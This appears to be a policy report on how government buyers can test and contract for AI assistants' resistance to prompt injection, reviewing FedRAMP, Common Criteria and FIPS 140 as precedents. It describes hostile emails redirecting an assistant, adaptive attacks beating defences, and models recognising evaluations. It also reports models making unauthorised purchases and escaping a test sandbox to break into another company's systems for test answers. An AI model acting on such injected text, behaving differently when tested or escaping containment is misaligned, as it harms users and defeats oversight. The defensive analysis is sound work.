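*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's results, reports that on the benchmark built from the 2025 competition, a single attempt succeeded about 18% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.1% of the time against the later Claude Mythos Preview. The rate for Mythos Preview stayed near zero even with 100 attempts. OpenAI has retired two of its prompt injection tests because recent models had almost perfect scores. A buyer with a five-year contract that relied on one of these tests would soon have been unable to use it to tell strong models from average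 ones.

A near-perfect score may mean that the model has become more robust or only that it has learned to resist the attacks in the test. OpenAI tried to distinguish the two by keeping some attackers out of training. In its fixed jailbreak tests, half the prompts came from an attacker program that it had not used to generate training data, and Astra still refused at high rates. Astra also did better than earlier models against unfamiliar attackers that changed their approach over several turns. Training against attacks can therefore help a model resist attacks it has never seen, so a vendor that trains on a wide range of attacks has done some of what the buyer wanted.

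But this protection is limited. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Good results on old attacks were a poor guide to how a defence would perform once someone had studied it. The objection is therefore largely right about a pass mark on a public test, though a buyer can still use such a test to reject products that fail even against old attacks.

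### Secret tests, repeated tests and bounties

The buyer could keep the test secret, as the GSA clause's right to run automated assessments would allow. This would stop the vendor from preparing for particular attacks, but secrecy is hard to maintain when the model runs on the developer's servers, because the buyer has to send its attacks there and the developer may log them. The contract can forbid training on the attacks, but the buyer also wants the vendor to fix the weaknesses they reveal. A practical compromise is to disclose the attacks that succeeded, replace them with new ones and keep the rest secret. Few cities have the skill to write good new attacks, so it would make sense for many buyers to share a test or use one from a government laboratory.

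Models may also recognise a test without having seen it before. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), an online essay by cheema, discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, reviewers found signs inside the model that it was treating the situation as a test and linked them to a choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The audits covered general conduct, not prompt injection specifically, and cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changes behaviour. Still, a buyer should make its test emails look like real mail, because a model might treat a message from "Test Tenant 7" with unusual care.

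Repeated testing addresses another weakness, which is that each result soon goes out of date. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 on September 1 and, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 on November 9. Even AIUC-1's quarterly tests could miss a version that was current for only ten weeks, as Fable 5.1 was. A contract can avoid this by requiring a test of each new version.

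Outside testers can assess a model and a revised version of it in under three weeks. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of whether the model would help someone evade biological screening. SecureBio got access on October 26 and sent preliminary findings four days later. With the outer filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request, and SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the update strengthened an inner safeguard that ordinary users would not have reached.

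This test led to a repair, but OpenAI had given SecureBio early access to the model, whereas the housing office would probably see a new version only when its vendor switched over. The city could require the vendor to stay on the old version until the new one passes, though this works only while the developer still offers the old one. The city also needs a remedy if the new version fails, such as a right to suspend payment.

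A buyer can also offer a bounty, paying outsiders who find new attacks. Bounty hunters choose their own methods and adapt to what they see, so they resemble real attackers more than a fixed test does. A bounty need not be very expensive. The human competition in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which covered ten models and five defences, offered $14,600 in prizes for the top seven places, including $8,000 for first. It also offered $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. Other competitors could take the $200 by finding a shorter attack, which encouraged them to improve attacks that already worked.

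However, a bounty does not produce an attack success rate. If nobody claims a $10,000 reward, the system may be difficult to break, or skilled attackers may have spent their time on other work. The city would also have to run the bounty on a copy of the assistant with invented tenants, so that a successful attacker could not read anyone's real case notes. Unless the contract sets a deadline for repairs, the city may pay for reports of weaknesses that the vendor does not fix.

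### Requirements on the vendor's process or on the damage

A buyer can specify the vendor's process instead of a score. For example, the contract could require the vendor to attack every new version, fix serious weaknesses within 30 days and rerun every attack that has worked before. OpenAI already does something like the last of these by checking new models against jailbreaks from earlier testing. A process requirement stays current because the vendor must keep looking for new attacks. But a vendor could follow the process with weak testers who find very little, which brings back the paperwork problem. The requirement is much stronger if the buyer chooses the testers.

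The contract can also limit what a successful attack can do, for example by requiring that the part of the assistant that reads mail can open only the sender's file. The Federal Register notice on AI agents lists this principle, least privilege, among the measures that organisations have begun to use.

Such a limit is easier to test than a model's resistance to persuasion. The tester can replace the model with a short program that follows every hostile instruction, then check whether that program can open a neighbour's file. If the file system blocks it, no email can get the file by that route, however it is worded. The tester does not need 299 attempts to show this, and the result still holds for a new model version unless the vendor also changes the permissions.

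The limit has to be enforced outside the model, because a model may not follow an instruction to be careful. OpenAI tested its models in realistic office software for mistakes such as unauthorised purchases, not for resistance to deliberate attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests without a policy telling it when to ask for approval, and in 7.4% with the policy. A payment system that rejected any order without a clerk's approval code would have stopped the remaining 7.4%, unless the system itself had a flaw.

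Limits on damage protect only against the harms that the buyer thought to block. A hostile email could still make the assistant promise a repair that nobody has scheduled. Email addresses are easy to forge, so an attacker who pretends to be a tenant might get that tenant's file unless the city checks identity some other way. Some products also need broad access to be useful. An assistant that looks for patterns in a building's complaints has to read all of them, so the city cannot restrict it to one tenant's file. For such a product, the city would have to rely more on human approval of outgoing messages and on repeated attacks by good testers, whose results are uncertain.

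## FedRAMP and what it checks in AI services

A hosted LLM such as ChatGPT is a cloud service, so a US agency's purchase of one usually comes under FedRAMP, the programme that assesses cloud services for federal use. FedRAMP checks how a vendor manages accounts, encrypts data, logs activity and recovers from failures, but it does not require anyone to test the model against jailbreaks or prompt injection. It has reviewed ordinary cloud services for more than a decade, and that record helps show whether vendors improve their products when the government makes security a condition of sale.

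### Levels, controls and assessors

The Obama administration created FedRAMP after a 2011 policy required agencies to move from their own servers to the cloud. Until then, each agency had vetted cloud services for itself, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same security requirements differently. According to the investigative news organisation ProPublica, one FedRAMP review was supposed to serve many agencies. A service that passes appears on a public marketplace, and other agencies can reuse the evidence from its review. Each agency still decides whether to use the service.

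The requirements depend on how much harm a breach could do. For most of its history, FedRAMP sorted services into Low, Moderate and High impact levels. At each level, the vendor must put in place a set of security controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of safeguards. *FedRAMP Controls*, a guide by the consultancy Elevate Consult, lists 156 controls for Low, 323 for Moderate and 410 for High in the 2023 edition. Typical controls include closing the accounts of staff who leave and encrypting stored data.

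In the traditional process, the vendor writes a plan explaining how it meets each control and hires an accredited outside firm to check. The assessors read documents, interview staff, scan for known flaws and run a penetration test, in which they might try to phish the vendor's employees or get from one customer's data into another's. An agency and then FedRAMP's own staff review the results. During the continuous monitoring that follows authorization, the vendor keeps scanning for flaws, reports the ones it has not yet fixed, and brings an assessor back every year.

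If the small vendor of the housing assistant wanted to sell it to a federal agency, the FedRAMP process might well catch a database that anyone on the internet could open. It would probably miss the boiler email, which arrives by a permitted route and doesn't break any password or encryption, unless a penetration tester thought to send one like it.

In May 2026, FedRAMP began calling its authorizations "certifications" and replaced the impact levels with classes. Class B roughly matches the old Low level, Class C matches Moderate and Class D matches High. Class A is a new entry level.

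### The 20x route

FedRAMP (2025) said it had been "operating in crisis" in late 2024. Final authorization took more than a year, sometimes nearly two, and only a little over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. In March 2025, GSA, which runs FedRAMP, announced a faster route called 20x.

The older route, known as Rev5 after the fifth revision of SP 800-53, relies on written explanations of each control. Under 20x, a vendor shows that it achieves certain outcomes, called key security indicators, using software to produce the evidence as far as possible. For example, a vendor might run a program that checks every storage disk daily and reports any that are unencrypted. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June that 20x was no longer just a pilot and that FedRAMP would accept no new Rev5 applications after June 11, 2027.

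FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 indicators, in groups such as identity management, incident response and supply chain risk. None mentions jailbreaks, prompt injection or data poisoning. Several cite the SP 800-53 control on checking inputs, but that control works best for fields with a known format, such as a date or a postcode. A hostile email can pass such a check because its format is valid.

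Other indicators could help against prompt injection if an assessor applied them with AI in mind. One calls for least privilege for "all user and non-user accounts and services", which could include the account an AI agent uses to open files. An assessor might then ask why the housing assistant can read every tenant's case notes. Another calls for automated testing of changes throughout deployment. A vendor could meet it partly by running a set of injection attacks whenever it installs a new model, which would solve much of the problem of out-of-date results. But a vendor could presumably also meet it by testing only its servers and access settings.

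FedRAMP's 2026 rules cut the deadline for reporting some security incidents to as little as 15 minutes, according to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The government could then learn of a successful prompt injection quickly, provided the vendor notices it and treats it as an incident.

### The AI fast track

On August 12, 2025, the council of federal chief information officers (CIOs) urgently asked FedRAMP to prioritize conversational AI for everyday use by federal workers. The fast track for these services opened six days later. To qualify, a service had to meet all five criteria in FedRAMP (2025).

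| Criterion | What the vendor must show | Effect on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Single sign-on, automatic creation and removal of accounts, access by role, and real-time analytics | Makes stolen or forgotten accounts less useful, but does not change how the model treats hostile text |
| Data separation | Protection of customer data; whatever a model learns from it stays with that customer unless the customer agrees | Keeps training from leaking data to other customers, but does not stop an assistant from emailing it out |
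| Demand | Interest from at least five large agencies, or a recommendation from the CIO council | None |
| Contract | Availability through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule | None in 2025; GSA has since planned to add its AI clause, with a right to test, to the Schedule |
| Speed | Ability to meet the 20x requirements within two months | None beyond the 20x requirements themselves |

These criteria only decide who is reviewed first. The security review comes afterwards, and it relied on the 20x indicators, so a vendor could complete both stages without reporting an attack success rate. The fast track allowed two months and SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took less than three weeks, so lack of time doesn't explain the omission.

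By December 2025, three services had met the fast track's criteria, and FedRAMP (2025) planned to act as the assessor itself for the first time. This avoids the problem of the vendor paying its assessor, but there is still pressure to approve, because the White House budget office expected agencies to adopt such tools rapidly and vendors were already offering them at heavy discounts.

### OpenAI's authorization and those that followed

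ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the fast-track list. OpenAI planned to complete a Low authorization by early November 2025, but a government shutdown that autumn delayed FedRAMP's work. FedRAMP's marketplace lists the service as certified from January 9, 2026. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced a 20x Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, which lets agencies build the company's models into their own software.

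OpenAI describes its FedRAMP evidence as security indicators, automated validation and continuing visibility into how the company operates the service. Agencies can inspect the supporting material through an online portal and see which security duties remain theirs. An agency that built a housing assistant on the API would therefore have useful evidence about OpenAI's systems, but it would still have to test the assistant itself, including the files and tools it had connected to the model.

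The authorization also covers a service whose model keeps changing. In April, the service's most powerful model was GPT-5.5. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that by early August OpenAI had added its GPT-5.6 models, weeks after one of them had taken part in an autonomous cyberattack. In that attack, OpenAI's models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into parts of the AI company Hugging Face's infrastructure to retrieve the answers to a test. This was not a failure of adversarial robustness, because no outsider had tricked the models, but it shows that an agency can learn little about the model inside a service from its FedRAMP authorization.

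Other AI services have followed. In *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, Will (2026) reported in early November that Perplexity, an AI search company, had become the first to earn a full Class C certification under the new rules. GSA and the Department of Agriculture can use its product. Google's Gemini for Government had a pilot Class B certification, and OpenAI's ChatGPT was one of more than a dozen services with a pilot Class C. Anthropic was among the vendors of nearly 100 products that had started the process. The classes reflect how much assurance FedRAMP expects for a given kind of use, not which model is hardest to attack, so an agency could not conclude from ChatGPT's higher class that it resists prompt injection better than Gemini.

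### NIST's unfinished guidance for AI

NIST has been working to fill this gap with overlays, which adapt the SP 800-53 controls to a particular kind of system, for example by adding controls or explaining how to apply them. In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper proposing overlays for five cases: LLM assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The overlays will draw on the taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues.

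NIST has made slow progress on its control overlays for AI systems. It had hoped to issue a first public draft in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released only an annotated outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), which covered predictive AI rather than LLMs. By October 20, the project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed no public draft. The project's name had changed because a September executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

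The Cyber AI Profile is a broader companion document that applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025 and held a workshop on it the following month. A final version may have appeared since, but this is unconfirmed. Organisations can choose which of the overlays' suggestions to adopt, so the suggestions will bind vendors only if a buyer or a programme such as FedRAMP requires them.

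FedRAMP's indicators cite neither the overlays nor the profile. Adding the overlays later should be fairly easy, since the indicators already refer to SP 800-53 controls. But FedRAMP has been certifying LLM services for most of a year without them, and government agencies may be using those services widely before NIST finishes. FedRAMP's review of Microsoft shows why it matters which happens first.

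### What happened with Microsoft's government cloud

In April 2020, Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of its Office services for sensitive data, reached FedRAMP for review. The Justice Department had already approved it and begun using it. According to ProPublica, which drew on internal documents and interviews with people involved, reviewers asked for diagrams showing where the system encrypted data as it moved between servers. Former reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied such detail. Microsoft never supplied enough to satisfy the reviewers, even for its email service, which was supposed to be the first of many services it documented.

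FedRAMP spent 480 hours and held 18 technical sessions on its review of Microsoft's GCC High before ending it in October 2023. Microsoft objected, and so did the Justice Department, which would have had trouble replacing the product. A new FedRAMP team reexamined the evidence in 2024 and found fundamental problems with scanning for vulnerabilities and fixing them on time. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024, largely because refusal would have disrupted the agencies that already used it. The authorization came with conditions and a warning to agencies.

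Microsoft disputes much of this account. It says it provided comprehensive documentation and fixed problems where possible, and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams it wanted. Microsoft also says it has met the conditions of the authorization.

The case partly supports Anderson's complaint about assessors. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two firms Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted they could not get the information needed for a proper assessment. Kratos still officially recommended the product. It denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions.

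But the main failure was that FedRAMP could not credibly threaten to refuse authorization, not that the assessors were paid. FedRAMP's own reviewers had no financial reason to please Microsoft, and they noticed the gaps within months. However, agencies could deploy GCC High during the review, so every new user made refusal harder. Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues had the same fear about AI. A good test of prompt injection would not help much if agencies already relied on the model for their daily work when the results arrived.

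### Whether vendors changed their products

The experience of one large and unusually complicated vendor does not show how FedRAMP affected other vendors. *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that 15 of the 24 agencies surveyed did not always use FedRAMP when they authorized cloud services. A vendor had less reason to make expensive changes if agencies would buy from it anyway. GAO also found poor-quality agency reviews, and ProPublica reports that FedRAMP went on to authorize many of the incomplete packages before it became stricter.

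Some vendors seem to do more than write documents. FedRAMP praised Meridian, a small company that sells training software, for automatically enforcing secure settings in some cases as well as reporting on them. That changes how the service runs, although FedRAMP has an interest in publicizing such examples. Microsoft says it has been redesigning its architecture for security since 2023, but Chinese hackers broke into government email accounts it hosted that year, so the redesign may have had little to do with FedRAMP. Neither FedRAMP's success stories nor ProPublica's investigation compares how often attackers broke into the same services before and after authorization, which would be better evidence.

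Some vendors have also resisted, telling FedRAMP in July 2026 that they lacked the resources to fix exploitable flaws within days. SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026) reports that the director, Pete Waterman, answered that vendors unable to fix dangerous flaws quickly should not sell to the government. The complaint suggests that the new rules demand real work, but the GCC High case leaves doubt about whether Waterman would remove a widely used service for missing a deadline.

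#### Separate government versions

Many vendors have met federal requirements by copying their commercial product into a separate government environment. According to the consultancy Aprio's *A Guide for Certified Cloud Service Providers CSPs Rev5 to FedRAMP 20x* (2026), the copy then tends to fall behind the original. Improvements made for the government may also not reach the commercial product. Aprio thinks FedRAMP 20x could let a vendor run one secure cloud for both government and commercial customers, and FedRAMP likewise wants vendors to spend less on processes that only the government needs.

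OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes separate versions of these products that initially lack some commercial features. This can make agencies safer, because an attacker cannot misuse a connection to email or files that the product doesn't have. Commercial customers don't get this protection, and agencies will lose it as OpenAI adds the missing features.

The models seem to be largely the same in both versions, since OpenAI advertises access to its most powerful ones. If FedRAMP required OpenAI to make a model more resistant to prompt injection, OpenAI would probably find it easier to retrain the shared model than to maintain a separate federal one, so other customers would benefit too. But FedRAMP's current requirements mostly concern accounts, networks and settings, which a vendor can easily change for just one customer.

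#### Cost, time and market entry

GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) found that cost estimates for authorization ranged from tens of thousands to millions of dollars. The traditional process usually required an agency to sponsor the vendor, which was a problem for companies with no federal customers. GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) called authorization "time-consuming and expensive" and said FedRAMP 20x would end the sponsorship requirement for AI providers.

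The programme has become faster. FedRAMP completed 144 authorizations in fiscal 2025, about two-fifths as many as in its first 13 years combined, though most came through the older route. OpenAI went from the fast-track list to a Moderate authorization in less than eight months, but it had a large security team and help from FedRAMP's staff, so a small vendor would probably take longer. According to Aprio, a vendor that has already automated its security checks will find 20x much easier than one that is equally good at compliance but hasn't automated them.

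Faster approval brings in more competitors, which gives agencies more opportunity to reject a weak product, but it also leaves less time for each review. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that FedRAMP had roughly two dozen employees and a $10 million budget, its lowest in a decade. People who had worked there called the program little more than a rubber stamp. A month later, *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) applied ProPublica's findings to AI and warned about the cuts to FedRAMP and about assessors that vendors pay.

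### FedRAMP's reply

GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP had undergone significant reforms since GCC High arrived in 2020, and that paying an assessor creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors. FedRAMP also says that 20x measures security outcomes, while the old process relied on a vendor's description of its own safeguards. This partly answers the paperwork objection, because a program that checks encryption every day provides better evidence than a vendor's written description of it, whoever pays the assessor.

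GSA's broader defence is that FedRAMP's role is to make sure agencies have enough information to decide for themselves, "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". White House guidance from 2024 called for more, including expert staff who could test vendors' claims, and ProPublica notes that agencies often lack the people for a thorough review. Even on GSA's narrower view, FedRAMP has good reason to ask AI vendors for attack test results that state the attacker, the number of attempts and the model version. It would not need to set a pass mark. An agency deciding whether to let a model read mail from the public would find those results more useful than most of what the 46 indicators now produce.

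## Common Criteria and cryptographic module testing

The US government began evaluating the security of commercial products almost thirty years before it set up FedRAMP, and the results varied widely. Laboratories that tested encryption products found security flaws in about half of them, and vendors fixed the flaws before the products received approval. Evaluations of operating systems led vendors to include some useful features, but they also produced a lot of documentation, and the evaluated systems were about as easy to attack as other systems.

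### The Orange Book and "C2 by '92"

In August 1983, a centre at the National Security Agency (NSA) published criteria for grading the security of computer systems, soon known as the Orange Book. The armed forces wanted to keep secret and unclassified data on the same computer, used by people with different clearances. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) explains that officials first paid contractors to develop such systems, then decided in the late 1970s to grade products that commercial vendors already sold. Lipner reviewed the criteria before publication and later led Microsoft's secure development programme.

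The classes ran from D, the lowest, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. A C2 system had to let users control who could open their files, keep a log of security events and clear old data from storage before reusing it. From B1 upward, the system also had to label files by classification and stop programs from copying secret data to places where uncleared users could read it. The top classes also set requirements for the system's design. At B3, for example, the part that enforced security had to be tamperproof and small enough to analyse and test, according to the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991).

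The drafters expected vendors to start at C2 and move up as customers asked for more, but few customers did. By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems had completed an evaluation at B2 or above. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security product that year for lack of a market, and IBM gave its B2 system to a security consultancy instead of continuing to sell it. The labels also made ordinary work difficult. The Naval Research Laboratory tried a system of this kind for military messages and found it almost unusable.

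The government then concentrated on a lower class, C2. NTISSC's *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* (1987) set a minimum level of protection for computer systems run by federal agencies and their contractors. Agencies had five years to comply, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Lipner reports 30 completed evaluations from 1984 through 1992 and 46 from 1993 through 1998, with 17 in 1994 alone. Much of the response therefore came after the deadline. Some of the 76 evaluations were of new versions of products that had already passed.

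Most large vendors submitted their standard operating systems for C2 evaluation, and agencies would soon have had trouble buying a commercial one without it. Other customers got the same access controls and logs without asking for them. This is a case of spillover, although Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added these features anyway.

The Orange Book could separate a stronger product from a weaker one where its requirements were specific. Its drafters had used IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes, as an example of a C2 product. RACF received only C1 in 1984, apparently because it didn't clear old data from reused storage. IBM's engineers thought clearing it would slow the computer too much. A competing product, ACF2, cleared the data and earned C2 at about the same time.

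Much of the book was less specific. Evaluators and vendors argued over its meaning in an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries. The book asked for little documentation at C2, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were insisting on detailed design documents, and vendors hired staff or contractors to write them. The documents satisfied the evaluators but did not help the programmers. The paperwork grew even though the evaluators worked for the government or non-profit research centres and vendors were not paying them.

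The scheme was also becoming impractical. It was open only to US vendors, and European governments had created their own criteria, so a company selling in both markets needed two evaluations. Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, recalls that the classes were meant for standalone computers, but by the 1990s most computers were on networks. Governments replaced both sets of criteria with Common Criteria at the end of the decade. Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good, largely because the government was too small a part of the market to change how vendors built their products.

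### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

A vendor first decides which parts of its product to submit. It then writes a *security target*, a document that describes the threats the product should resist, the conditions in which customers will use it and the security functions it provides. The vendor can write its own list of requirements or follow a *protection profile*, a template for a type of product. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) gives the example of a profile for web browsers, which covers handling cookies securely, deleting browsing data and isolating the process that displays web pages.

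The vendor also chooses an evaluation assurance level (EAL), from 1 to 7, which describes how closely the evaluators examine the product. At EAL1, they mainly check that the functions work as documented. At EAL4, they also study the design and some of the source code, and at EAL7 the vendor must supply a mathematical treatment of the design. A higher level gives a buyer more reason to believe the claims in the security target, but those claims may be limited.

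The vendor then pays a private laboratory, licensed under a national scheme, to examine the product and the documents, an arrangement that Anderson criticised. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate. According to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), the process takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Countries that have joined the Common Criteria arrangement accept one another's certificates, which solved the problem of products being evaluated twice. In 2015, Lipner counted 17 countries that carried out evaluations and nine more that accepted the results. Since 2014, member countries have generally recognized certificates only up to EAL2, unless the product follows a profile that the countries developed together. Mutual recognition saves vendors a lot of money, but it also lets them look for the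 most lenient laboratory in any participating country.

### Windows 2000 and its mild attacker

In October 2002, Microsoft obtained a Common Criteria certificate for Windows 2000 at EAL4, about the highest level a general-purpose operating system could expect to reach.

The security target followed the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which the NSA had based on the old C2 class. The profile assumed that users were well managed and meant no harm. It covered accidental or casual attempts to get around security, but not determined attacks by hostile, well-funded people. It also assumed that any other computer the system communicated with was under the same management, which is not true of a computer on the internet.

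The computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro drew attention to these assumptions in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2003), which Janovsky and colleagues cite as showing that an assurance level means little without the conditions behind it. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The certificate remained valid because the evaluation did not have to consider outsiders sending hostile traffic.

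A more recent example is a network camera certified in Norway. Its report stated that attackers had "no chance" of connecting a malicious device to the camera's local network. Janovsky and colleagues infer that the laboratory probably never tested the network interface, where many buyers would expect an attack. They also mention anecdotal evidence that some vendors, instead of fixing flaws, exclude parts of a product from the evaluation so that the laboratory has less to attack.

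A vendor could do the same with the housing assistant by writing a security target that assumes all incoming mail comes from honest tenants. The assistant could then earn a valid certificate and still follow the instructions in the boiler email.

### Fixed tests in the US and a new scheme in Europe

By 2005, some of the bodies running national schemes doubted that these evaluations were worth the effort. Independent researchers had been finding flaws in commercial software since the late 1990s, and certified products had done no better than others. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the US scheme, responded by requiring products to follow approved protection profiles that specify the security features and the tests for them. In 2014, NIAP announced that broad evaluation of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify the cost, and that laboratories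 would test only certain features, in a prescribed way.

US rules generally require buyers for national security systems to choose evaluated products, so a vendor that wants those sales must have its products tested. Under the fixed profiles, a vendor can no longer assume there is no attacker or exclude the weakest part of its product from evaluation, and buyers can compare two firewalls that passed the same tests. But the tests mostly check whether features such as login and encryption work correctly, and are much less likely to reveal an unexpected way around those features.

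The European Union kept more of the emphasis on attackers. Its Common Criteria scheme, EUCC, has applied since February 2025 and issues certificates at two levels, "substantial" and "high". Evaluators have to imitate a more capable attacker for a "high" certificate, and Common Criteria grades attackers by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment they need. Vendors must also keep watching for new vulnerabilities after certification. The scheme is voluntary unless a law or a buyer requires a certificate, and it is too new for anyone to know whether certified products have fewer flaws.

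### Known flaws in certified products

The best data on vulnerabilities in certified products come from Janovsky and colleagues at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic. They collected the documents for 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, most of them archived, and wrote software to match the products with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. They found 362 certified products with at least one known vulnerability and 3,114 vulnerabilities in all.

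That is about 7% of the certificates, but the true share is probably higher, because the software could match only 684 certificates to a product in the database. The 362 are more than half of those, but that share is likely to be too high, since products often enter the database because someone has reported a flaw in them.

About 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before the affected product received its certificate. The laboratories may have missed some of these, but some were probably in parts of the product not submitted for evaluation, and vendors may already have patched others.

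Janovsky and colleagues also tested whether products that underwent stricter evaluation were more secure. They used a rank correlation, which is −1 if products with higher evaluation levels always have fewer or milder flaws, and 0 if there is no relationship. They left out smart cards, whose flaws rarely appear in the database.

| Requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
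|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |

Products with stricter evaluations had less severe flaws, but almost as many. This is modest evidence for evaluation, particularly for testing products and searching them for vulnerabilities. It does not establish that evaluation caused the difference, because vendors that pay for a stricter evaluation may write software more carefully anyway. The study also had no comparison group of similar uncertified products. The most common kinds of flaw were much the same as in open-source software.

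Vendors can make minor changes to a certified product through a maintenance update, without repeating the whole evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 such updates for products with known flaws. One update left a vulnerable feature in the product and revised the manual so that customers would keep it switched off. Another, three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. Several updates included an argument that a flaw lay outside the evaluated part of the product, with the reasons given in a document that customers could not see.

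Changes like these support Mariia Bakhtina's warning that a certificate does not show whether a product is secure today. Bakhtina, of Masaryk University, gave the warning in an interview by Zorz (2026), *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*.

#### ROCA and EUCLEAK

Chips for smart cards and identity documents receive some of the most demanding Common Criteria evaluations, in which laboratories try to extract secret keys with specialised equipment. The laboratories missed two flaws in Infineon chips.

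The first, called ROCA, became public in 2017. RSA encryption depends on two large prime numbers that nobody else can guess. To save time, Infineon's software generated each prime with a formula that made it much less random than it should have been. An outsider could recognise an affected key from its public half and, for common key lengths, calculate the private half at a realistic cost. The flaw affected hundreds of thousands of Estonian identity cards, which Estonians could use to vote online.

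The certificates did little to help Estonia learn of the flaw. In June 2017, a memo to EU governments named two affected products from a company that built on Infineon's chips. Estonia's cards contained a different certified chip with the same faulty software, and the government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before municipal elections. Janovsky and colleagues later used their software to link 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to those.

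A second study, *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024), mapped these references across all certified products and identified about a dozen components on which at least a tenth of the products relied. A flaw in one of them could affect many buyers at once, as ROCA did.

Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security company, disclosed the second flaw, EUCLEAK, in 2024. He measured the electromagnetic signals an Infineon chip gave off while creating digital signatures and used them to recover the secret key. The attack worked on the YubiKey 5, a popular device for logging in to accounts. An attacker needed the device itself and about €11,000 of equipment, so most owners faced little risk. But by Roche's account, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. Skilled testers with good equipment can miss the same flaw many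 times, especially if they repeat attacks they already know.

### FIPS 140 and the flaws that testing found

FIPS 140 is the US federal standard for cryptographic modules, the chips or software inside a product that encrypt data and protect the keys. NIST and its Canadian partner have run a validation programme for these modules since 1995. Federal agencies must use validated modules when they encrypt sensitive data. NIST regards data encrypted by any other module as unprotected, according to its archived page *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. The requirement is unusually strong because, in principle, a vendor without a certificate cannot sell agencies a module for this purpose.

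As in Common Criteria, the vendor pays an accredited laboratory, and the government reviews the results. The laboratory first tests each encryption algorithm by giving the vendor's software a set of inputs and comparing the outputs with the correct answers, and any mismatch is a failure. It then assesses the whole module at one of four security levels. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) divides these checks into reading documents, inspecting source code and operating the module. In one of the operating checks, the tester enters a secret key as an authorised user and then confirms that the wrong user cannot do so. Other checks only establish that the vendor's documentation is complete.

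NIST has published figures for how often the laboratories found problems. LinuxSecurity's *FIPS Testing Finds Lots Of Mistakes In Crypto IT* reports the counts that the programme's director, Annabelle Lee, gave in 2002. The module flaws involved physical security, random number generation or key management. The later figures come from two 2011 NIST handouts, *ITL’s Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)* and *ITL’s Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP)*.

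| Share with security flaws found in testing | 2002 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Modules | 80 of 164 (49%) | 61% |
| Algorithm implementations | 88 of 332 (27%) | 8% |

This is the clearest evidence from these schemes that a purchase requirement led vendors to fix their products. According to the 2011 handouts, vendors corrected the flaws during testing, before the module received its certificate. The fixes could also reach many products, since the same module may be part of hundreds.

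NIST argues that without the programme, the federal government would have had less than an even chance of buying correctly implemented encryption. This slightly overstates the benefit, because vendors or their customers would have found some of the flaws eventually. NIST also runs the programme and does not report how serious the flaws were. Some of the laboratories' findings were not security problems. Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002) reported that almost all the products evaluated by then had errors in their documentation.

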